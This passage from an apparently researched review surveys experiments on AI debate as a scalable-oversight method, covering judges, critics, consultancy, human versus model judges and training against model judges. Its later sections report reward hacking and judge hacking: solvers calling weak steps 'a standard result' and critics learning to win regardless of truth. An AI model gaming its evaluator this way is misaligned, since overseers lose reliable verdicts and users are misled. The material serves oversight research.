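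They also ran a small experiment with programs as debaters and judge. The judge identified handwritten digits from six pixels and was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, it was right 89% of the time. Part of this improvement came from the judge having only two digits to choose between. When it could name any of the ten and every wrong answer counted as a win for the liar, it was right 74% of the time.

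In both examples the judge can be sure of the last step, because anyone can test a small number for primality and the debaters couldn't fake a pixel. Debates in ordinary language end with a step that the judge has to assess. Claude Opus 4 got such a step wrong when it accepted the objection that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs contains a hidden moral claim. If a judge made that mistake during training, it would reward the debater who raised the bad objection.

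Irving and colleagues raise this worry themselves, noting that people often judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that a debate that follows one line of argument may be a poor way to weigh many pieces of weak evidence. Their rules also let a debater win by refuting any one of the opponent's points, which keeps debates short. Under LMCA's rubric, however, one false remark wouldn't outweigh a decisive objection.

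*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company could argue that its AI research agent, trained through debate, won't sabotage its work, for example by reporting false results. One of the argument's four main claims is that an agent that does well in debate is mostly honest. This would be false if judges rewarded convincing but unsound objections.

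### Hidden text and visible problems

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a baseline for measuring whether debate helps. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this resembles the ordinary use of AI, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

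In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, also a model, saw only their arguments and any quotations, which a program checked against the story. It chose the right answer 48% of the time without help, 54% after consultancy and 76% after a debate. With the full story, it would have been right about 92% of the time.

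Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to win the judge over. Judges became more accurate in debates, where the extra persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. They became less accurate in consultancies, where it mostly helped models defend wrong answers.

The verified quotations probably explain much of debate's success here, because a debater defending the wrong answer couldn't invent a passage. Khan and colleagues accept that without this check, a debater could make up a different story. Their experiment shows that debate can give a judge evidence it lacks, but it is less informative about whether a judge can assess an objection to reasoning it can already see.

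Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this with nine sets of questions. For six of them, including mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but it was hardly better than letting the judge answer alone. On the text-only questions among these six sets, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, and its effect on Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been due to chance. The weakest and strongest judges did better without debate.

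Consultancy was a weak baseline because the experimenters made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believed the consultant would score 50%. When the consultant could choose its answer, it was right on 84% of the text-only questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, so that judge would score 84% on them.

Kenton and colleagues also examined this version, which they call open consultancy. Consultants convinced the judge about equally often whether they had chosen the right answer or a wrong one. When a second model argued against the choice, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones.

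### A critic that can agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, examines the solution and says whether it agrees, with reasons. Neither is forced to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the same proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

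The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed solution. The experimenters used 976 programming problems, whose solutions must pass hidden tests, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, a model must work out a rule from a few example grids of coloured squares and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which here averages the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". If 74 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all of them is right 74% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because its F1 for "incorrect" is 0.

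The table shows how much macro-F1 changed with a critic, and the share of all solutions that the judge wrongly accepted.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Wrong solutions accepted: consultancy | Wrong solutions accepted: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 18.3% | 8.3% |
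| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 13.3% | 14.9% |

The critic clearly helped three of the five judges. The changes in the other two could be chance, though an effect smaller than 3 to 5 points might have gone unnoticed. The three judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions, and they rejected correct ones no more often than before. This is valuable if developers use the verdicts for training, because accepting a wrong solution rewards bad reasoning.

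Extra text or computation doesn't explain the gain. On the two Qwen pairs, Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second consultant that defended its own solution. The larger judge improved by 2.1 points, which could be chance, and the smaller one worsened by 5.6 points.

The size of the gain depended heavily on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself, which sometimes led the Qwen3.5-35B judge to invent faults. In one case, it rejected a correct program that both debaters had approved. It thought one line would corrupt a list, but the line above prevents that.

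With simpler instructions, the judge's score in consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score in debate hardly changed (0.83 to 0.85). Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, so about half of the original advantage came from instructions that had lowered the consultancy score. The experimenters didn't try simpler instructions on the puzzles, so debate's advantage there may be overstated too.

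### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of merely reporting them.

The macro-F1 scores in the next table are calculated from the paper's error counts. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking, such as tracing the program or testing a new input, when it reached a correct verdict. The ranges cover full transcripts and versions with only the opening statements.

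| Debaters and judge | Judge alone | Critic | Judge checked: no critic | Judge checked: with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.74 | 0.90 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

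In the three pairs that gained, the critic was 12 to 20 points better than the judge alone. In the other two, it was about equal or worse. The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage isn't enough to produce a gain.

One programming problem shows what checking can add. The task was to build a tree, a diagram in which each point below the top branches from one above it. Each point has a count that includes itself and everything below it, and the counts must add up to a requested total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, because the top point's count is 3 and the other two counts are at least 1 each. The proposer's program wrongly accepted totals as low as 3.

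Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge mostly reran the examples from the problem statement, which the program passed, and approved the program. When a critic objected that the program's lower limit was too low, the judge tested it with three points and a total of 3, saw that it would build a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another problem. The critic correctly warned that the program would fail when the input was 0, though it was wrong about what the program would print. The judge then wrote a table of test results in which the program has a special rule for 0 and prints the right answer. The program has no such rule, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

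Claude Opus decided which verdicts involved real checking, and no human tested its decisions. Each figure on the programming tasks is based on only 51 to 89 correct verdicts, but the drop for gpt-oss is far too large to be sampling error. A greater worry is that a model reviewer could mistake a description of a check for a check. For example, the table gpt-oss invented looks like careful work to anyone who doesn't read the program. Claude Opus might also have been more generous to another version of itself, which received nearly perfect marks.

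### Checking or copying

The second condition may not be needed to explain the results. A judge that just copied the critic's verdict would improve whenever the critic was better than the judge alone, so it would have improved on the same three pairs and not on the other two.

On those three pairs, the judge's score after hearing the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own score. Elasky and colleagues also rejudged the first pair with a larger judge and with both sets of instructions. The scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 in consultancy but only from 0.83 to 0.85 in debate, close to the critic's 0.86. A better judge made almost no difference with a critic present, as one would expect if the verdict came mainly from the critic.

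The error rates are similar too. In the first pair, the critic objected to a correct solution in 3.5% of cases, and the judge rejected a correct solution in 3.4%. These may not be the same cases, but there is little sign that the judge was rejecting bad objections to correct solutions.

Copying the critic doesn't explain the results for every pair. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.79 in debate when its critic scored only 0.73, so it must have overruled the critic fairly often, even though it seldom seemed to check anything. In the tree example, too, the judge did more than repeat an objection. But the two conditions either both held or both failed in every pair, so we can't tell from five pairs whether checking matters on its own. A clearer test would insert false objections into some debates and count how many the judge rejected.

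Deferring to these critics was often sensible. When they objected, they were right between 67% and 97% of the time, depending on the pair. But the experimenters had told the critics to be accurate. Debate is supposed to work even when a debater lies, and a judge that defers would have no protection against a critic that argued for rejecting a good solution or approving a bad one.

### Where critics went wrong

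The critics approved wrong solutions more often than they objected to correct ones. They approved wrong solutions in 7% to 20% of all cases, and objected to correct ones in 1% to 2% of the puzzles and 3% to 11% of the programming problems. In most of the wrong approvals that Claude Opus reviewed, the critic had accepted the proposer's interpretation of the problem and checked the solution only against that.

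False objections to programs are probably more common because they are easier to believe. In one case, the critic worked through a correct program by hand, skipped a step that reduces a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the skipped step, but the critic repeated the same calculation. On a puzzle, another critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and kept to that reading even after the proposer quoted the row again.

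These replies also did little to help the judges. On the three pairs that gained, the verdict was the same with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases, and the scores did not reliably differ. With Qwen3-4B as judge, the later speeches changed 104 rejections to approvals and 28 approvals to rejections, but macro-F1 didn't improve. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three.

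This seems to count against the 2018 theory, in which debaters need several rounds to narrow a dispute to something the judge can check. But a critic of a computer program can name a failing input straight away, so these tasks may not need several rounds. In deployed systems, one independent critique could provide most of the benefit with less computation. Later speeches could still be useful in training, which Elasky and colleagues didn't test.

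### Tasks without a test to run

Programs and puzzles suit debate unusually well because the judge can confirm an objection by working through a specific case. The objection that poverty restricts freedom has no equivalent test. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that critics will also help with research proposals and writing by pointing out hidden assumptions.

The researchers left mathematics out because a bad argument can still reach a correct final answer. In one trial debate, the proposer's answer to an inequality problem was correct, but the critic had accepted its most important step without verifying it. Comparing the verdict with the right answer would have counted the debate as a success.

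Even programming tests can be wrong. In an earlier trial on the benchmark BigCodeBench, debate appeared to make judges accept 90% of the wrong solutions, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced the problem to faulty tests and unclear instructions. One task was to list dates, including both the first and last day. That gives ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but the test accepted only nine, so judges that approved a correct list of ten were marked wrong.

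### Debaters who try to agree

If a weak judge can't settle a dispute between stronger models, the models could try to settle it themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level, on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its original answer. In the collaborative condition, the models looked for the main source of their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. The judge then read the discussion and chose an answer.

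| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the better of the two models | 64.6% |

Collaboration did much better than debate, but debate was a weak baseline here. Choosing at random between the two models' answers would have been right half the time.

The collaborative result depended almost entirely on which model adopted the other's answer, and the judge had very little effect. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607.

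This also explains why the weakest judges benefited most from collaboration. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the debaters, collaboration was on average 6.3 points more accurate than debate for the weakest judge on each set of questions. For the two stronger groups of judges, it was 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. A better judge can learn more from a debate, but its skill makes little difference when it accepts an answer automatically.

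To test whether the weaker model simply deferred to the stronger one, Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment on questions chosen so that each model was right about half the time. Collaboration still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons and averaged about 59% accuracy, so the discussions did help somewhat. But on the hardest set of questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 led the judges to the right answer only about 35% of the time, so the model with the right answer must have given it up more often than it persuaded the other.

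Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for seeming honest but rejected this because both could then win by telling the judge the same consistent lies.

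## People and models judging the same kind of debate

In most of these experiments, a model stood in for a human judge, so the results carry over to people only if people and models respond to debates in similar ways. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both on the same kind of debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their results support the title's claim about humans better than its claim about weaker models.

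### What the judges already believed

Carro and colleagues had every judge choose an answer both before and after reading the debate, because a judge that is right 90% of the time afterwards may have learned a lot from the debate or may already have known 90% of the answers.

The researchers chose 10 scientific and technological developments that they expected most people to know little about, such as 3D-printed organs. For each topic, they wrote 10 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement. Each topic also had a true and a false general belief. For supersonic aircraft, the true belief is that humans have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound, and the false one is that nobody has done this reliably.

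One pair of statements concerns American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research, then lost interest after concluding that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will find the false statement more plausible.

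About half the people in each condition held the true general belief about their topic and half held the false one. Where the numbers were uneven, the experimenters randomly dropped responses from the larger group. This balance let them count changes of mind in both directions, since a debate would have had few mistakes to correct if nearly everyone had started out right. It also means that people's starting accuracy of about 50% is partly a product of the design.

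No experts checked the statements, and a judge who knew the history of supersonic flight could reasonably choose the "false" statement in the supersonic pair. The American ban dates from 1973, three years before Concorde entered commercial service, so there was hardly an existing market to constrain. The government had also spent years funding an American supersonic airliner, until Congress cancelled it in 1971.

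Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements, and each copy took three turns of up to 100 words. Unlike the critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the debaters had to defend their assigned statements regardless of what they knew. In the consultancy condition, the judge could ask the consultant questions. The results cover 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models.

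### How people responded

Among the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched to the right answer and four to the wrong one. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The 16-point gain from debate probably overstates the effect. The group started below 50%, perhaps by bad luck, and its final accuracy isn't clearly better than chance. Another 232 people read debates of the same kind and answered before going on to a group discussion. When they are included, accuracy across all 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a smaller gain of about 10 points but one with much firmer evidence.

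Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit extends to related questions. For example, after reading about American policy, a person might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How models responded

The larger models knew most of the answers before the debate. The last two columns of the table show how often judges changed a wrong answer to the right one, and how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one. These figures were calculated from the paper's counts of changed answers.

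| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers changed to right | Right answers changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (all 324) | 48.5% | 58.6% | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% |

GPT-5.2's gain was the only statistically significant change among these models. Claude Sonnet 4's fall was just short of significance.

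People's 10-point gain doesn't show that they weigh arguments better than the models, most of which gained little or nothing. GPT-5.2 had only 15 points left to gain, and a judge who starts out mostly right has more right answers to lose. If a group of people started with 85% of the answers right and changed their minds at the rates in the first row, they would gain about 5 points by correcting 35% of their wrong answers and lose about 14 by abandoning 16% of their right ones. Their accuracy would drop to about 77%, slightly below Claude Sonnet 4's.

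This example is unrealistic in that people who know an answer are harder to talk out of it. The same is true of models, so their low rates in the last column may reflect knowledge more than skill at weighing arguments. A model that knows about Concorde doesn't need to follow the debate to reject the claim that supersonic aircraft don't exist. The correction rates are a better guide, but each is based on only 14 to 30 wrong answers. They don't suggest that people are generally better at weighing arguments, though Claude Sonnet 4 looks worse.

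Three much smaller open-weight models did badly. Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, fell from 72% to 48%. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second, so its answers depended largely on the order of the arguments.

### Telling a model what to believe

Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief so that the models would start near 50%, as people did. Averaged over both instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Both gains were significant, and Gemini's was about as large as people's. The other three larger models hardly changed.

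GPT-5.2's average combines two opposite effects. Its score rose from 86% to 99% when it was assigned the true belief, and fell from 17% to 6% when it was assigned the false one. Without an assigned belief, it had gained more from debate than any other model.

Assigning a model a false belief is a poor way to simulate a mistaken person. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft don't exist lacks a fact that GPT-5.2 has and was instructed to set aside. Models were also told to answer authentically from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may have interpreted these demands as contradictory. If a model gives priority to the role, a debate mainly provides it with better arguments for keeping the assigned belief.

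### Judging claims about COVID-19

A year earlier, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on COVID-19, a subject people have strong opinions about, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks.

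Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim, citing both reliable and unreliable websites, and the judges could question the debaters. Over 448 debates, people's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Sceptics gained as much as people with mainstream views. In 448 consultancies, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Differences between the judges weaken the comparison with consultancy. The debate judges had all taken part in the consultancies first, and the experimenters picked 51 of them partly for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. Better judges with more practice might have done better in either condition. But selection and practice can't explain why the same people were more accurate after a debate than before it.

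The gain of 7 points is smaller than in Carro and colleagues' later experiment, but people seem to have responded to the debates in much the same way. According to the paper's figures, they corrected 45% of their wrong answers and abandoned 15% of their right ones, compared with 35% and 16% in the later experiment. They gained less mainly because they had fewer wrong answers to correct.

GPT-4o judged correctly 69.8% of the time after a debate, almost as often as people (70.1%). Rahman and colleagues then gave it personas copied from the human participants, including their age, politics and answers to questions about the pandemic. With these personas it was correct 77.3% of the time, or 78.5% when the debaters were also given the persona.

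Assigned beliefs seem to have helped model judges in one study and left them near 50% in the other, but the instructions were very different. The general beliefs assigned in Carro and colleagues' study nearly determined the answer, and before the debate models chose the matching statement 87% of the time. The COVID-19 personas answered about a dozen broad questions, such as whether vaccines are safe. These answers seldom settle whether a specific claim is true, and even people with mainstream views started at only 64%. A persona could therefore affect how a model read the arguments without determining its conclusion. It is unclear why this would raise accuracy by almost 9 points.

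The 78.5% is a final score, and GPT-4o may have learned many of the answers from its training text, so the figure isn't evidence that models weigh arguments better than people, either.

### Questions that neither judge can answer alone

A fairer comparison would use questions whose answers neither people nor models know. The science-fiction stories in Khan and colleagues' experiment nearly meet that condition, because the judges hadn't read them. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and the model judge's from 48% to 76%, a gain of 28 points for both. But both could rely on verified quotations, so they may not have had to assess many difficult arguments.

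People are also sensitive to presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and chose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. In most debates, the experimenters had rewritten one side's arguments, for example by adding jargon, padding or logical fallacies. The rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right.

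This figure may be higher than it would be for ordinary jargon and padding, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges. The padded versions also contained an extra supporting reason, which could legitimately strengthen the argument. Still, the result shows that rewrites chosen because they swayed models can also sway people.

People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The experiment used only four stories, and the true side spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The gap looks like the bias seen in small models, but the two stories in which the true side spoke first may have been easier.

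GPT-5.2 was clearly more accurate than people on Carro and colleagues' questions, with 90% of its verdicts correct against 59% of theirs. But debate is meant for questions that the judge can't already answer. The important skill on those questions is responding well to good reasons, and these experiments don't show that either people or models are better at it.

### Votes and panels

Several judges might do better than one, and some researchers hope that juries would also be harder for a debater to exploit. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The 65.3% was the best result for people in the experiment, but it represents only two more groups than the unweighted vote got right.

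Groups gained more than individuals partly because of how majorities work. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The 324 individuals were right 48.5% of the time before the debate and 58.6% after it. At those rates, majority votes would be right about 48% and 63% of the time, so a 10-point gain for individuals becomes a 15-point gain for groups without any discussion. In rooms where people talked after reading the debate, accuracy stayed between 62% and 63%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

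The calculation assumes that judges make their mistakes independently, which models do much less than people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows or contradicts it. If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges provide about as much information as this number of independent ones:

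effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine models and a correlation of r = 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The figure for human annotators on the same items was 5.8. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten models were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

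Most of Carro and colleagues' model panels contained copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which should share even more of their errors. In panels of three, two copies had the true general belief and one had the false one, or the reverse. Majority voting raised these panels' scores from 50.5% to 53.8%, and weighted voting raised them from 52.5% to 55.3%. Neither gain was significant, and panels of seven did no better.

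These panels aren't a fair test of voting among models, because in half of them most members were instructed to believe something false. That half was right 12% of the time both before and after the debate, so the design made an overall result near 50% almost inevitable.

No method of combining model judges made them significantly more accurate than they were before the debate. Requiring three copies of a model to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after their discussion.

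When panels of identical models were allowed to end in disagreement, judges in the minority gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of three, 25.8% of minority judges with the true belief abandoned the correct answer and 17.7% of those with the false belief adopted it, though this difference could be due to chance. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Carro and colleagues suggest that this pattern could challenge Irving and colleagues' premise that refuting a lie is easier than lying. They also offer a less worrying explanation, that models may hold to an assigned false belief more firmly than to a true one.

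The pattern reversed in panels that mixed five different models with varied personas. With seven judges, 27.8% of minority judges who were wrong switched to the right answer, while only 11.1% of those who were right switched away from it. These panels' accuracy fell from 61.3% to 58.3% after they read the debate, then rose to 64.3% after discussion, a net gain of 3 points.

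## What happens when debaters are trained against a model judge

A judge's mistakes do more harm if developers use its verdicts to train the debaters, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. This training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the highest rewards. A debater that wins because of a judge's mistake will therefore tend to repeat what it did.

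### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 50 right and argues for every answer. The judge accepts all 50 correct answers and rejects 40 of the 50 wrong ones, so it is right 90% of the time. In each of the ten wrong answers it accepts, the model calls the weakest step "a standard result", and the judge never questions a step described that way.

If each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, the model's average reward is 0.6. The model could raise this by learning to solve more of the questions, but it's easier to call its weakest step a standard result every time. If it does that, which researchers call reward hacking, the judge accepts all 100 answers and the average reward rises to 1, though 50 answers are still wrong. The judge's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, even though the judge itself hasn't changed.

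If the judge had made its ten mistakes at random, the model would have had no pattern to learn. Wrong answers would have earned 0.2 on average and correct answers 1, so training would have favoured correct answers. You can't tell from a judge's accuracy on ordinary arguments whether its mistakes are random or follow a pattern.

A debater can also exploit mistakes that have no obvious pattern by trying repeatedly. This judge accepts one wrong argument in five. If a model drafts ten arguments for a wrong answer and the judge's decisions on them are independent, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

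### Solving mathematics problems for a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic can prevent this. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model judge sets the reward. The team trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which received no training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself.

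In the baseline, the model writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The model's reward is the share of votes in favour. In the debate condition, the same model also trains as a critic, which reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge votes. If the solver's reward is 0.75, the critic's is 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained the solver using an answer key instead of the judge's verdicts.

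They measured reward hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (a × b − c × d) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, b the wrong answers it rejects, c the wrong answers it accepts, and d the correct answers it rejects. The MCC is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. In the example with 100 answers, it is 0.82 before training. Once the judge accepts everything, the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0.

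In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then declined. This is much clearer evidence of reward hacking than a falling MCC, which could also occur because a better solver's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. With a critic, the MCC took much longer to fall and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training | Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
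|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Debate | Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate's peak was 2.1 points higher, which is 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak. When nobody knows the right answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't stop training at the best moment.

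Some of this stability may come from slower training. In debate, each update to the model was a quarter of the size used in the baseline, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how long the judge would have stayed reliable at the slower rate.

Another experiment suggests that the debate matters too. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts then stayed most reliable when the solver could reply to the critic, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable with neither. When it could reply, the solver became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critique.

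Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. The researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which is often enough to point out a mistake in a calculation but too short for many philosophical objections.

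The reward also influenced the models more than their instructions did. In most runs, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward when the judge rejected them, and by the end of training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, which could agree with the solver, might change in the same way if developers trained them like this. The effect can also be helpful. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak.

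The ways the model learned to please the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than the mathematics it learned. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because the judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect the model's behaviour on many others.

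### A critic that wins too often

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training models to win debates. Its debaters defended assigned answers. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) let the solver choose its own answer, as Kenton and colleagues did. Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge.

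The solver's accuracy on new problems rose during training and ended up higher than without a critic, though lower than with an answer key. But in the longer of two versions of the debate, the critic learned to win whether or not the solution was correct, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. A stronger judge slowed this but didn't prevent it.

One possible reason the solver kept improving while the verdicts got worse is that training compares several attempts at the same problem, so only the differences between their rewards matter. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. If 80% of solutions are correct, its verdicts are right only 28% of the time, but a correct solution still gets five times as much reward as a wrong one on average.

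A developer who only wants better solutions might accept this, but a person who relied on the trained critic for advice would be badly misled. Without an answer key, nobody could tell whether the remaining difference in rewards still favoured correct solutions.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate, under which the critic always gains from a rejection, has no incentive to be honest and gets the last word. They suggest penalising the critic for objections the solver can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether these changes would solve the problem or just lead the critic to exploit the judge in subtler ways.

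Their results come from one random seed, and they put more work into the instructions for debate than for the baseline. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues had limited its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Harder problems, more capable models and strict word limits could help explain why the judge held up better in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

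It isn't clear that the critic needs training. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitated training by generating several outputs and keeping the one that did best with the judge. Optimising the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimising both sides. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, however, fixed critics did no better than the baseline. Selecting outputs may be a poor substitute for training here because, as Wells and colleagues point out, it can only find behaviour the original model already shows occasionally.

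### Whether honesty helps a debater win

Debate training should favour honesty if it is easier to win with the truth. Some evidence for this comes from mathematics, where a solver gave correct answers despite being instructed to give wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues think it did so because correct solutions were easier to defend.

In another, less encouraging experiment, they rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether by supporting the solution or attacking it. The critic could learn which solutions were correct, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

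Moral and political questions have no answer key, but researchers can still test whether models argue better for positions they favour. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) put 300 such questions to four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each question five times, reworded it, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer after the rewording. They treated these answers as the models' beliefs, though they call this a fairly weak way to measure belief.

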